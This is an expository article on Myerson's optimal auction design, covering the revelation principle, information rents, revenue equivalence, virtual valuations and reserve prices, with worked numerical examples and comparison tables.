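# Myerson's virtual valuation and the optimal auction as a benchmark for buying work from privately informed agents

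## Screening agents who know their own type

Optimal auction theory studies how a seller should sell when only the buyers know what they are willing to pay. It belongs to mechanism design, the study of how to choose the rules of a sale, contract or vote when participants hold private information and act in their own interest. Roger Myerson's *Optimal Auction Design* (1981) proved the central result of optimal auction theory by finding the selling procedure with the highest expected revenue among all possible procedures. Under it, the seller compares buyers by their virtual valuations, which are their values minus a deduction for the cost of keeping buyers truthful. The same argument applies to a firm or government that buys work from suppliers who alone know their costs, except that the deduction becomes an addition to each supplier's cost.

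Myerson's simplest example has one seller and one buyer. The object is worth nothing to the seller, who thinks the buyer's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100. Efficiency requires that the buyer always get the object, because he values it more than the seller does. But a seller who follows that rule earns nothing, because any positive bid wins and the buyer will never admit to more than a tiny value. If the seller instead names a take-it-or-leave-it price p, the buyer accepts with probability (100 − p)/100, so the seller's expected revenue is p(100 − p)/100. The best price is 50, which brings in 25 on average, compared with 24 at a price of 40 or 60.

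That price also prevents half the trades. When the buyer's value is below 50, the seller keeps an object the buyer values more, and the resulting loss is 12.5 averaged over all cases. Buyers with values above 50 pay less than the object is worth to them, and their gain is another 12.5, also averaged over all cases. A seller who could see the buyer's value would charge exactly that value and earn 50 on average. Economists call this full-information surplus the first best. The Bayesian optimum is the most a seller can expect to earn when they know only how likely each value is.

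A single posted price can earn at most 25 here, but the seller could also haggle, charge a fee for the right to make an offer, or sell a lottery ticket for the object. To show that 25 is the Bayesian optimum, we need a way to describe every such scheme and show that none earns more.

### Types, mechanisms and constraints

The principal is the party that sets the rules, and an agent is a party that knows something the principal does not. The terms come from the study of delegation, where Ross (1973) defined an agent as someone who acts for, or on behalf of, a principal. Mechanism design uses "agent" more loosely, since bidders in an auction represent only themselves. In their work on auctions with risk-averse buyers, Maskin and Riley argued that the principles of optimal auctions carry over to a much wider class of principal-agent problems, which justifies the looser use.

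An agent's type is its private information, here a single number such as a value v. The principal's beliefs about the type form a distribution, where F(v) is the probability that the type is v or less and the density f(v) is the rate at which F rises at v. In the example, F(v) = v/100 and f(v) = 1/100 for v between 0 and 100. Myerson lets each buyer have a different distribution, but he assumes that the seller and the other buyers know each distribution and that knowing one buyer's value reveals nothing about another's. He also assumes that everyone is risk neutral, meaning they care only about their average gains.

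A mechanism is a set of rules that turns the agents' bids or messages into an allocation and payments. In a direct mechanism, each agent privately reports a type and sends no other message. Let q(r) be the probability that an agent who reports r gets the object, and p(r) the amount that agent expects to pay. These two functions describe the mechanism. The lottery fits this form. Suppose a buyer who reports less than 40 gets nothing and pays nothing, a buyer who reports between 40 and 60 pays 20 for a half chance of the object, and a buyer who reports 60 or more gets it for 50. A buyer with a value of 70 gains 20 by telling the truth and only 15 by claiming to be worth 50, and no other buyer gains by lying either. The seller earns 24 on average. Tossing a coin to choose between a price of 40 and a price of 60 would give the same result.

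Two conditions decide whether a direct mechanism will work as planned. Individual rationality requires that every type do at least as well by taking part as by staying out:

v·q(v) − p(v) ≥ 0 for every v.

Incentive compatibility requires that no type gain by reporting some other type r:

v·q(v) − p(v) ≥ v·q(r) − p(r) for every v and r.

With several buyers there is also a limit on supply, since the probabilities of winning one object cannot add up to more than one.

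With more than one agent, incentive compatibility has two versions. In the weaker, Bayesian version, each agent does best on average by reporting honestly if the others are honest. In the stronger version, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the others report. In his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) considers a mediator who helps two people trade an object. The object is worth either 0 or 80 to the seller and either 20 or 100 to the buyer, with even odds in both cases. If the mediator splits the difference between the reported values, a seller with a value of 0 expects to gain 30 by being honest and 45 by claiming a value of 80, so the plan is not incentive compatible even in the Bayesian sense.

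Myerson repairs the plan by making the lie less attractive. If the reports are 0 and 100, the two still trade at 50. If only one trader is keen (a seller at 0 facing a buyer at 20, or a buyer at 100 facing a seller at 80), they trade with probability 5/6, at a price that leaves the reluctant trader with no gain. A keen seller now has an expected gain of 33.33 whether honest or not, so honesty is an equilibrium. It is not a dominant strategy, because a seller who found out that the buyer had reported 100 would get 50 by being honest and an expected 66.67 by lying. The plan therefore depends on the traders speaking to the mediator separately. In one meeting in twelve, a mutually beneficial trade now fails to happen.

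The best-known mechanism in which honest reporting is a dominant strategy is the second-price auction, which William Vickrey proposed in 1961 in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidding below one's value cannot lower the price and may forfeit a profitable purchase, while bidding above it can only add purchases at a loss. Bulow and Roberts (1989) point out in *The Simple Economics of Optimal Auctions* that honest reporting is also a dominant strategy in Myerson's optimal auction. A seller in Myerson's setting therefore loses no revenue by requiring that honest reporting be a dominant strategy.

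### The revelation principle

Most real selling procedures are not direct mechanisms. Bulow and Roberts list posted prices, sealed bids at the first or second price, ascending and descending auctions, all of these with reserve prices or entry fees, and the "all-pay" auction, in which losers also pay their bids. No such list can be complete, because a seller can invent a game with any number of moves. Myerson gets around this with the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is a direct mechanism in which honest reporting is an equilibrium and everyone has the same expected payoff.

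The proof starts with any mechanism and an equilibrium of it, in which an agent of type v makes the move s(v). In a new procedure, each agent reports a type, and the principal makes the move s(r) under the old rules for each agent who reports r. If everyone is honest, the outcome is the same as in the old mechanism. If an agent of type v reports r instead, the principal plays s(r) in place of s(v). The agent could have played s(r) in the old mechanism but would not have gained by it, since s(v) was an equilibrium choice. So no agent gains by lying in the new procedure. Every type was willing to take part before and still is, because the payoffs have not changed.

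Suppose two bidders in a first-price auction, where the winner pays the winning bid, have values drawn evenly from 0 to 100. Vickrey showed that in equilibrium each bids half of their true value. In the equivalent direct mechanism, the bidders report their values and the seller enters half of each report as the bid. Bidders have no reason to understate their values because the seller already lowers their bids for them. A bidder with a value of 80 who reports 80 has a bid of 40, wins with probability 0.8 and expects to gain 32. Reporting 60 would produce a bid of 30 and an expected gain of 30.

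In practice, a search through all conceivable games becomes a choice of two functions, q and p, subject to the constraints above. Myerson notes that when there are only finitely many types, the objective and all the constraints are linear, so standard linear programming will find the answer. The one-buyer example needs no model of haggling, because any equilibrium of any haggling procedure corresponds to some incentive-compatible q and p. The best pair sells the object for 50 to any buyer who reports 50 or more. Direct mechanisms are not meant to describe real institutions, and *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), a Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences background paper for that year's Nobel prize in economics, describes researchers "translating back" from the solution to something more realistic. In this example, the realistic version is a posted price of 50.

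The principle guarantees that honesty is one equilibrium of the direct mechanism, but there may be others with worse outcomes. Eric Maskin gave the first general treatment of that problem in 1977, according to the Academy's paper. The argument also assumes that the principal will keep to the announced rules. If a buyer refuses a price of 50, the seller knows that the buyer's value is below 50 and would now like to ask for 25. A buyer with a value of 60 who expects this may refuse the first offer and wait. Riley and Samuelson make this point in *Optimal Auctions* about auctions with a second round of bidding. Buyers who expect the second round adjust their bids in the first, and the seller ends up with less than if buyers had believed there would be only one round.

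### Hidden types and hidden actions

Myerson's lecture distinguishes adverse selection, the problem of getting agents to share what they know honestly, from moral hazard, the problem of getting them to put in effort that nobody can monitor. A builder's knowledge of what a job will cost is a hidden type, while the care the builder takes after signing is a hidden action. The principal responds to adverse selection by screening, which means offering a set of options from which agents of different types choose differently. The revelation principle extends to both problems, with the principal collecting reports and then recommending actions that the agents find it in their interest to follow. In the optimal auction, the principal only has to get agents to report honestly. When suppliers have private costs and also choose their effort, the principal must get them to follow the recommendations too.

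Screening does not require an auction, or even competition between agents. Mussa and Rosen (1978), in *Monopoly and Product Quality*, studied a monopolist who sells a product in several qualities and knows how tastes vary across the market, but cannot tell one customer from another. If the monopolist could tell them apart, it would sell each customer the efficient quality at a price equal to the customer's whole benefit. When it can't, and offers the same versions at the same prices to everyone, keen customers buy the cheaper version meant for others. The monopolist does better by making the cheaper version slightly worse. Because that version's quality was efficient to begin with, a small cut loses almost no profit on the customers who buy it, but it makes the version less tempting to keen customers and so allows a higher price on the better one. If there are enough keen customers, the monopolist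 may stop serving the others altogether. The seller in the one-buyer example faces the same trade-off when it gives up sales at low values to charge more at high ones.

### Origins

According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2020), a rigorous analysis of auctions became possible only after John Nash extended non-cooperative game theory beyond zero-sum games in the 1950s, and Vickrey and John Harsanyi then found ways to handle players with private information. Vickrey modelled each bidder's value as a random draw from a distribution that everyone knows. He considered contracts let by sealed tender as well as sales, and he wanted to get the object or the job to the right party, not to maximise revenue. He compared particular auction formats rather than searching over all possible ones. Leonid Hurwicz introduced incentive compatibility in 1972, and Allan Gibbard stated the first version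 of the revelation principle in 1973. Several researchers, including Myerson, then independently extended the principle to agents who are uncertain about each other's types.

By the end of the 1970s several people were close to the optimal auction. Mussa and Rosen's formula for the extra revenue from serving a given type of customer is the same as Myerson's virtual valuation. Riley and Samuelson, whose article appeared a few months after Myerson's in 1981, worked out the best reserve price for auctions that treat all bidders alike and award the object to the highest bidder. They learned of Myerson's paper only after deriving their main result. They credit a 1979 paper by Milton Harris and Artur Raviv, which dealt with evenly spread values, with the first discussion of optimal auction design. The published version, by Raviv and Harris (1981), in *Allocation Mechanisms and the Design of Auctions*,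 shows that an auction similar to the open English auction is optimal in a certain class of environments. Myerson's treatment was the most general of these. It allowed for bidders whose values come from different distributions, in which case the best auction may sell to someone other than the highest bidder.

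## Truthful reporting and the information rent

Incentive compatibility imposes an inequality on the winning probability q and the expected payment p for each of the infinitely many pairs of true and pretended types. Myerson replaced these inequalities with two conditions. First, q must not fall as the type rises. Second, each type's expected gain must equal the lowest type's gain plus the area under q between the two types. Once the seller has decided who gets the object, the second condition determines every type's expected payment up to the choice of the lowest type's gain.

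### Two types imitating each other

Let U(v) = v·q(v) − p(v) be the expected gain of an honest agent of type v. With several bidders, q(v) and p(v) are averages over the other bidders' types, assuming that the others report honestly. An agent of type v who reports r wins with probability q(r) and pays p(r), just as an honest agent of type r would. The only difference is that winning is worth v − r more to the liar. Lying therefore brings in U(r) + (v − r)·q(r), and incentive compatibility becomes

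U(v) ≥ U(r) + (v − r)·q(r) for every v and r.

Suppose v is higher than r. The inequality above keeps the high type from imitating the low one. Swapping the two letters gives the inequality that keeps the low type from imitating the high one, and together they confine the difference in gains:

(v − r)·q(r) ≤ U(v) − U(r) ≤ (v − r)·q(v).

If a buyer with a value of 60 wins half the time and a buyer with a value of 70 wins 80% of the time, the second buyer must gain between 5 and 8 more than the first. If the second buyer won only 30% of the time, the difference would have to be at least 5 and at most 3, which no payments can achieve. So q(v) cannot be lower than q(r) when v is higher than r, a property called monotonicity.

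To find the exact gain, divide the range from the lowest type a up to v into small steps of width δ. Over each step, U rises by at least δ times the winning probability at the bottom of the step and at most δ times the probability at the top. Adding up the steps puts U(v) − U(a) between the areas of two staircases, one just below the curve q and one just above it. The two areas differ by δ·(q(v) − q(a)), which is never more than δ. As the steps shrink, both areas approach the area under the curve, so

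U(v) = U(a) + ∫ₐᵛ q(s) ds.

This is the envelope formula, and it means that U rises with the type at a rate equal to the probability of winning. *Notes on the Revenue Equivalence Theorem* explains why with a bidder who mails a bid and then realises that the object is worth a small amount ε more. The expected payment depends only on the bid, so it stays the same, and the bidder gains an extra ε whenever the bid wins. The bidder would now prefer to bid a little more, but the benefit would be negligible. In a second-price auction with two bidders whose values are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, raising the bid by ε wins the object in an extra fraction ε of cases, for a profit of at most ε each time.

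The standard envelope theorems require the set of choices to have a particular mathematical structure, which the bids or messages in a mechanism may lack. *Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets* (Milgrom and Segal, 2002) showed that the formula for the slope holds wherever the slope exists, even without that structure.

Conversely, if q never falls and the envelope formula holds, the mechanism is incentive compatible. If v is above r, then U(v) − U(r) is the area under q from r to v. Since q is at least q(r) throughout that range, the area is at least (v − r)·q(r), as incentive compatibility requires. The same reasoning applies when the agent exaggerates, so that r is above v. Because q is never negative, U never falls, so individual rationality holds for every type if it holds for the lowest.

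Truthful reporting requires monotonicity as well as the envelope formula. Suppose a seller gives the object free to any buyer who reports less than 50, and pays 50 to any buyer who reports 50 or more, who then goes without the object. An honest buyer with value v gains v if v is below 50 and gains 50 otherwise, which fits the formula. A buyer with a value of 80 gains nothing extra from a small lie, but by reporting 40 gets the object for free and gains 80 instead of 50. *The Converse Envelope Theorem* (Sinander, 2022) proves that the envelope formula is equivalent to a first-order condition, the usual calculus test for a best choice. That test checks only small changes in the report, so monotonicity is needed to rule out gains from large lies.

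### Why serving low types is expensive

Hartline (2016) graphs the formula with the type on the horizontal axis and the probability of winning on the vertical axis. For an agent of type v, the rectangle with width v and height q(v) has area v·q(v), which is the value to the agent of its chance of winning the object. If an agent of type zero gains nothing, the part of the rectangle under the curve q is the agent's gain and the part above the curve is the payment. The gain is the information rent, which the agent keeps because the principal cannot see the agent's type.

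When a seller charges a single buyer a price of 50, the curve is at zero below 50 and at one from there on, so a buyer with a value of 70 has a rent of 20. Suppose the seller also wants to give buyers with values between 40 and 50 a half chance of getting the object, while still selling it outright to those above 50. This adds a block under the curve that is 10 wide and one half high, with an area of 5. The whole block lies to the left of every type above 50, so the rent of each of these types must rise by 5.

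| Buyer's value | Chance of winning, price of 50 only | Rent | Chance of winning, with half chances added | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 45 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 70 | 1 | 20 | 1 | 25 |
| 100 | 1 | 50 | 1 | 55 |

The half chance costs 20. If the full price stayed at 50, a buyer with a value of 70 would still pay it, gaining 20 instead of the 15 the half chance would bring. But a buyer with a value of 52 would switch to the half chance, gaining 6 instead of 2. To keep that buyer, the seller has to cut the full price to 45, and the buyer with a value of 70 then pays 45 as well.

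The seller collects 20 from the tenth of buyers who take the half chance, which adds 2 to average revenue. The price cut means the seller collects 5 less from each buyer with a value above 50. These are half of all buyers, so the cut costs 2.5 on average. Average revenue therefore falls from 25 to 24.5, even though the seller now serves more buyers. Myerson's virtual valuation deducts this kind of loss from the value of each type the seller might serve.

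The information rent is the payment a supplier receives above its full cost, which includes wages, the supplier's own effort and a normal return on capital. If a firm offers 60 for a job and a supplier can do it for 45, the supplier's rent is 15. A supplier with a cost of 60 gets no rent, although its accounts may show a profit because accountants do not treat the return on the owner's capital as a cost.

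The supplier's cost of 45 already includes payment for its effort, so the rent is not a reward for effort either. If the firm could see that cost, it could pay 45 and still get the job done. The size of the rent depends on how the firm treats suppliers with higher costs, because a low-cost supplier can pretend to be one of them.

### From the allocation to the payments

Since the payment is the value of the agent's chance minus the agent's gain, the envelope formula gives

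p(v) = v·q(v) − ∫ₐᵛ q(s) ds − U(a).

Once the seller has chosen q, only U(a), the gain of the lowest type, is left to choose. To maximize revenue, the seller sets it to zero, the lowest value that individual rationality allows.

Brown University's lecture notes *Myerson's Optimal Auction Design* (2025) give an equivalent version of the payment rule. For each increase in the chance of winning, the buyer pays the size of the increase times the type where it occurs. In the lottery described earlier, the first 50% chance starts at a report of 40 and costs half of that, or 20. The second 50% starts at 60 and costs 30, so buyers who report 60 or more pay 50 in total. In the table above, the second 50% starts at 50 and costs 25, so the full price is 45.

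Deriving the payment rule from the slope of q, as many textbooks do, fails even for a posted price. In that case, q is flat except at the jump, where it has no slope, so the calculation gives a payment of zero instead of the price. Apt and Heering (2022), in *Characterization of Incentive Compatible Single-Parameter Mechanisms Revisited*, found gaps of this kind in several standard accounts and proved that the payments are unique, up to a constant, for every q that never falls. The staircase argument avoids the problem because it does not use the slope of q.

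With several bidders, the seller can apply the same rule separately to each set of rival bids. If the mechanism is deterministic, a bidder's probability of winning jumps from zero to one at the lowest bid that would beat the others, and a winner pays that amount. In a second-price auction, this is the second-highest bid. The payment rule doesn't depend on the distribution of types. Myerson points out that bidders will therefore still take part and report honestly even if the seller has misjudged the distribution, although the seller may then choose a less profitable allocation.

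### Revenue equivalence

Two mechanisms with the same q and the same U(a) for each bidder raise the same expected revenue, because q and U(a) fix the expected payment of every type. This is the revenue equivalence theorem. Vickrey had found it for particular auctions, and Myerson derived the general version as a corollary of the envelope formula.

Klemperer's *A Survey of Auction Theory* lists the conditions under which the revenue equivalence theorem applies to the familiar auction formats. Bidders must be risk neutral, and their private information must be independent draws from the same continuous distribution. The bidder with the highest draw must always win, and a bidder with the lowest possible draw must expect to gain nothing. Under these conditions, the theorem also covers objects whose value to one bidder depends partly on what the others know.

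If two bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the higher value always wins, a bidder with value v wins with probability v, so q(v) = v. The bidder's rent is the area under q up to v, which is v²/2. The expected payment is v² − v²/2, which is also v²/2. Averaged over all values, each bidder pays 1/6, and the seller earns 1/3.

Calculating each auction's revenue directly gives the same answer. The higher of the two values averages 2/3 and the lower averages 1/3. In a second-price auction, the seller receives the lower value. In a first-price auction, both bidders bid half their value, so the winning bid averages half of 2/3, or 1/3. Levin also checks that the bidders' rents and the seller's revenue add up to the winner's average value of 2/3. The rents average 1/6 for each bidder, and the remaining 1/3 goes to the seller.

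The theorem also gives a quick way to find equilibrium bids. In an auction where the higher value wins, a bidder with value v must pay v²/2 on average, so one can solve for the bid that produces this payment under the auction's rules and then confirm that it is an equilibrium. The table applies this method to four auctions that Levin lists.

| Auction | Equilibrium bid | Bid at a value of 0.8 | Average payment at a value of 0.8 |
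|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | v | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| First-price | v/2 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Winner pays the average of the two bids | 2v/3 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| All-pay | v²/2 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The theorem equates average prices across auction formats, but the price in any single auction may differ. With two bidders, Vickrey's formula implies that the variance of the price is four times as large in a second-price auction as in a first-price one. Klemperer notes that a risk-averse seller would therefore prefer the first-price auction. Even the average prices can differ when bidders are risk averse or their types are correlated.

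The theorem also allows different equilibria of the same auction to raise different revenue. Hartline describes a second-price auction in which one bidder always bids 1 and the other always bids 0. Neither can gain by changing their bid, and the seller earns nothing. The first bidder wins even when the second has the higher value, so the allocation differs from that of the equilibrium in which both bid their values.

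Differences between the bidders can have a similar effect. Vickrey considered one bidder whose value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and another whose value everyone knows. In a first-price auction, the bidder with the lower value sometimes wins, which never happens when both bid honestly in a second-price auction. The first-price auction raises more on average when the known value is above about 0.43, and less below that.

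Revenue also depends on the lowest type's gain. If the seller paid each of two bidders 0.05 for attending, the same bidder would win as before, but revenue would be 0.1 lower. A seller who already leaves the lowest types with nothing can raise expected revenue only by changing who gets the object. *Optimal Mechanisms* (Hartline, 2013) gives the example of a second-price auction with a reserve price of 1/2 and the same two bidders, with values between 0 and 1. A quarter of the time, both values are below 1/2 and the seller keeps the object. Half the time, only one value is above 1/2, and that bidder pays the reserve price. In the remaining quarter, both values are above 1/2 and the price averages 2/3. Expected revenue rises from 1/3 without the reserve price to 5/12 with it.

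## Virtual valuation and the revenue-maximising auction

The reserve price of 1/2 raises revenue by changing who gets the object. To find the best allocation, the seller needs to know how much each possible sale adds to revenue once the rents of all types have adjusted. Myerson calculated this by averaging the rents over all types. In the optimal auction, the seller uses the result to choose the winner separately for each combination of bids.

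### From rents to virtual valuations

Take one bidder whose value lies between a and b. By the envelope formula, type v has a rent of U(a) plus the area under q from a to v. The average rent is therefore

E[U(v)] = U(a) + ∫ₐᵇ ( ∫ₐᵛ q(s) ds ) f(v) dv.

The double integral takes each type v in turn and adds up q(s) for every s below it. Myerson reverses the order, taking each s in turn and asking which types count it. A thin strip of area q(s) ds is part of the rent of every type above s, and the bidder's type is above s with probability 1 − F(s). So

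E[U(v)] = U(a) + ∫ₐᵇ q(s)·(1 − F(s)) ds.

With a price of 50 and a value spread evenly from 0 to 100, q is one above 50 and zero below. The integral of 1 − s/100 from 50 to 100 is 12.5, which is the buyer's average gain in the one-buyer example. Brown University's notes start from the payments instead of the rents and justify the same swap in the order of integration by Tonelli's theorem, which applies whenever the integrand is never negative.

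The bidder's chance of winning is worth v·q(v) to type v, and the seller receives whatever part of this the bidder does not keep. Subtracting the average rent from the average of v·q(v), and writing v for s, gives the bidder's expected payment:

E[p(v)] = ∫ₐᵇ [ v·f(v) − (1 − F(v)) ]·q(v) dv − U(a).

Taking f(v) outside the square brackets turns the integral back into an average over types:

E[p(v)] = ∫ₐᵇ [ v − (1 − F(v))/f(v) ]·q(v)·f(v) dv − U(a).

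The expression in square brackets is the virtual valuation, which economists often write as φ(v):

φ(v) = v − (1 − F(v))/f(v).

With several bidders, expected revenue is the sum of their expected payments. In any incentive-compatible mechanism where the lowest types gain nothing, this sum equals the expected virtual valuation of the winner, counted as zero when nobody wins. This is the expected virtual surplus, meaning the expected surplus from the sale computed with virtual valuations in place of true values.

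When values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, a buyer with value v has a virtual valuation of v − (100 − v), or 2v − 100. Buyers with values between 40 and 50 therefore have virtual valuations from −20 to 0, averaging −10, which explains why revenue fell when the seller offered them a half chance. They make up a tenth of buyers, so the offer changes revenue by 0.1 × 0.5 × (−10) = −0.5, from 25 to 24.5.

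### What a virtual valuation measures

Hartline reads the two parts of the formula as a gain and a loss. The seller can collect v by serving type v at a price of v, but doing so lowers what the seller can charge higher types. The fraction (1 − F(v))/f(v) is the ratio of buyers with higher types to buyers at v, so the loss is large when there are many of the former and few of the latter. At the top of the range there are no higher types, so the virtual valuation equals the value.

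A virtual valuation is not the amount a bidder would pay. In the example, a buyer with a value of 60 has a virtual valuation of 20, would pay up to 60, and actually pays 50 when the seller posts that price. Payments and virtual valuations are equal only on average. The buyers who accept a price of 50 have virtual valuations spread evenly from 0 to 100, with an average of 50.

The deduction for a given type measures the rent that the seller must leave to other types in order to serve it. This differs from the bidder's own rent. At a price of 50, a buyer with a value of 100 has a rent of 50 but a deduction of zero, while a buyer with a value of 50 has no rent and a deduction of 50.

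A virtual valuation can also be negative, as it is here for every value below 50. A buyer with a value of 30 would pay 25, but the virtual valuation is −40 because selling to buyers with that value would lose the seller more on buyers with higher values than it would bring in.

A bidder's virtual valuation depends on the seller's beliefs as well as the bidder's value. If the seller thinks the value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10, a bidder with a value of 8 has a virtual valuation of 6. If the range is 0 to 20, it is −4. The bidder wants the object just as much in both cases, but in the second the seller has more to lose from a low price. Bulow and Roberts point out that a bidder's demand can therefore rise while the bidder's chance of winning and expected gain both fall.

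The average virtual valuation over all types equals a, the lowest possible value. This follows from the revenue equation. If the seller always sells to the bidder and leaves the lowest type with no gain, the price must be a, and revenue is the average virtual valuation. *Recurring Themes in Auction Theory and Mechanism Design* (Quint, 2023) uses this fact to compare auctions.

### Choosing the winner

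A seller who works with true values cannot set the best price for each possible value separately. In Hartline's example, the best price is 0.2 for a buyer with a value of 0.2 and 0.7 for a buyer with a value of 0.7, but no mechanism can charge both, because the second buyer would pretend to be the first. Virtual valuations account for the revenue lost to this incentive to misreport, so the seller can choose the outcome with the highest virtual surplus separately for each combination of reports.

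Let v₀ be the object's value to the seller. For each combination of reports, the best choice is to sell to the bidder with the highest virtual valuation if that valuation exceeds v₀, and otherwise to keep the object. No other rule can do better on average, because this one does at least as well in every case.

The rule must also be monotone, meaning that a bidder who wins with one report would also win with any higher report. Otherwise, no payments would make honesty worthwhile. The rule is monotone when the distributions are regular, that is, when each bidder's virtual valuation rises with the bidder's value. Hartline lists the uniform, normal and exponential distributions as regular. When a distribution is irregular, as those with two separate peaks often are, the seller has to treat some range of values alike, a procedure called ironing.

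Under the payment rule from the envelope formula, the winner pays the lowest value with which they would still have won, and losers pay nothing. If the highest virtual valuation among the rivals is m, the winner pays the value at which their own virtual valuation equals the greater of m and v₀.

With one buyer, the optimal auction is a posted price. In the one-buyer example, the virtual valuation 2v − 100 turns positive at v = 50, so the best price is 50. Counting cases without a sale as zero, the virtual valuation averages 25, so no other scheme, including haggling, entry fees and lotteries, can bring in more than 25 on average.

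Myerson interprets a bidder's virtual valuation as the highest value the seller could place on keeping the object and still be willing to sell it to that bidder if there were no other bidders. He calls this the bidder's priority level.

### Identical bidders and the reserve price

If all bidders have the same regular distribution, the one with the highest value also has the highest virtual valuation. The optimal auction is then a second-price auction with a reserve price r that solves

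r − (1 − F(r))/f(r) = v₀.

When bidders' values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the object is worth nothing to the seller, the virtual valuation is 2v − 1 and the reserve price is 1/2. With two bidders, the higher value m has density 2m. Without a reserve price, the higher bidder always wins, so expected revenue is the integral of (2m − 1)·2m from 0 to 1, which is 1/3. The part of the integral below 1/2 contributes −1/12. A reserve price of 1/2 removes this part and raises expected revenue to 5/12, an increase of 25%. No auction can have higher expected revenue, because this one already keeps every positive virtual valuation and excludes every negative one.

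Riley and Samuelson explain why even a small reserve price raises the expected revenue of a seller who has no use for the object, although it means refusing some positive bids. Suppose the reserve price is 0.1. The seller loses a sale only if both values are below 0.1, which happens 1% of the time, and the lost price would have averaged only 0.033. The seller gains when one value is below 0.1 and the other above it, which happens 18% of the time, and the price then rises by 0.05 on average. The expected gain is 0.009 and the expected loss about 0.0003. The same reasoning shows that the best reserve price is always above the seller's own value.

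Other auctions also give the seller 5/12. One is a first-price auction with a reserve price of 1/2, in which a bidder with a value v above the reserve bids v/2 + 1/(8v), according to Riley and Samuelson. Another is a second-price auction with no reserve price and an entry fee of 1/4. A bidder with a value of 1/2 is just willing to pay the fee, because half the time the rival stays out and the bidder gets the object without paying anything more.

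A right to match a rival's offer, which tenants often have when a landlord sells a house, raises less revenue than the optimal auction. Riley and Samuelson let the first buyer name a price of at least 1/2 and the second buyer take the object at that price. The first buyer never offers more than 1/2, and the second buyer takes the object whenever their own value is above 1/2, even if the first buyer's is higher. The reserve price is optimal, but revenue is 3/8, 10% below the optimum, because the object sometimes goes to the buyer with the lower virtual valuation.

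### Why the number of bidders does not matter

The equation for the reserve price does not include the number of bidders. The reserve price only determines whether the seller sells to the highest bidder or keeps the object. That depends on whether the highest bidder's virtual valuation is above v₀, and the other bidders do not affect that valuation. Roughgarden (2016), in *Revenue-Maximizing Auctions*, observes that a seller might still expect more competition to require a higher reserve price, since bidders in a first-price auction bid more aggressively when they face more rivals.

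The same conclusion follows from a direct calculation by Laffont and Maskin (1980), in *Optimal Reservation Price in the Vickrey Auction*. Suppose an object is worth nothing to the seller, who raises the reserve price from r to r + ε. The increase matters only if all bidders but one have values below r. If the remaining bidder's value is above r + ε, the seller collects ε more. If it lies between r and r + ε, the seller loses a sale at r. With n bidders, the expected gain and loss are approximately

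gain: n·F(r)ⁿ⁻¹·(1 − F(r))·ε

loss: n·F(r)ⁿ⁻¹·r·f(r)·ε.

The number of bidders enters only through n·F(r)ⁿ⁻¹, which multiplies both lines and so cancels when the seller sets them equal. This leaves 1 − F(r) = r·f(r), the condition for the best price to a single buyer. Hartline explains that the reserve price is irrelevant if a rival has bid above it, and otherwise the seller is in effect facing one buyer. The best reserve price is also the same when the seller has several identical objects and each bidder wants one.

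The number of bidders affects how much revenue the reserve price adds. With n bidders whose values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the reserve price of 1/2 adds (1/2)ⁿ/(n + 1) to expected revenue.

| Bidders | Revenue without a reserve price | Revenue with a reserve price of 1/2 | Increase | Chance of no sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.250 | – | 50% |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.417 | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.531 | 6.3% | 12.5% |
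| 5 | 0.667 | 0.672 | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.01% | 0.1% |

With ten bidders, at least two almost always have values above 1/2, so competition sets the price. Reserve prices matter most in markets with few bidders, and Roughgarden reports that they helped most there in a field test by Yahoo.

### When the bidders differ

Bulow and Roberts give an example with two unequal bidders and an object worth nothing to the seller. A's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10, and B's anywhere between 10 and 30. B always values the object more, so in an open English auction with no minimum bid, B wins and pays the price at which A drops out, which averages 5. A minimum bid of 10 raises revenue to 10. The best single minimum bid is 15, which always excludes A and excludes B a quarter of the time. The seller then receives 15 three-quarters of the time, or 11.25 on average.

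The virtual valuations are 2v − 10 for A and 2v − 30 for B. A's is positive above a value of 5 and B's above 15, so the two bidders face different reserve prices. If both values are above their reserve prices, A wins unless B's value is at least 10 higher than A's.

If A's value is 8 and B's is 17, A has a virtual valuation of 6 and B has one of 4. A wins, although B's value is more than twice A's. A pays 7, the value at which A's virtual valuation would equal B's.

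The expected revenue of this auction is the average of the highest virtual valuation, counting zero when both are negative. A's virtual valuation is spread evenly from −10 to 10, and B's from −10 to 30. The calculation has two parts:

- Half the time, B's value is above 20 and B's virtual valuation is above 10, so A cannot win. B's virtual valuation averages 20 in these cases, which contributes 10 to expected revenue.
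- The other half of the time, B's virtual valuation is spread evenly from −10 to 10, just like A's. This is the auction with two identical bidders on a scale ten times as large, so the average is 10 × 5/12, or 25/6. It contributes half of that, or 25/12.

The total is 10 + 25/12 = 145/12, or about 12.08. That is 7.4% more than the English auction earns with a minimum bid of 15.

The improvement of 0.83 comes entirely from sales to A. One time in eight, B is below 15 and A is above 5, and the seller now sells to A instead of keeping the object. A's virtual valuation averages 5 in these cases, which adds 0.625. One time in sixteen, both are above their reserve prices and A has the higher virtual valuation. It exceeds B's by an average of 10/3, which adds 0.208.

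A pays about 1.04 on average and B about 11.04. When B wins, it pays 15 or A's value plus 10, whichever is greater, so if A's value is 9, B pays 19. Myerson explains that favouring the weaker bidder discourages the stronger one from understating a high value. Without the handicap, if B's value were 28, B would know that A could never push the price above 10.

| Selling procedure | Chance of no sale | Chance that A wins | Revenue | Bidders' gains | Surplus lost |
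|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English auction, no minimum bid | 0 | 0 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| English auction, minimum bid of 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| English auction, minimum bid of 15 | 1/4 | 0 | 11.25 | 5.625 | 3.125 |
| Optimal auction | 1/8 | 3/16 | 12.08 | 5.21 | 2.71 |

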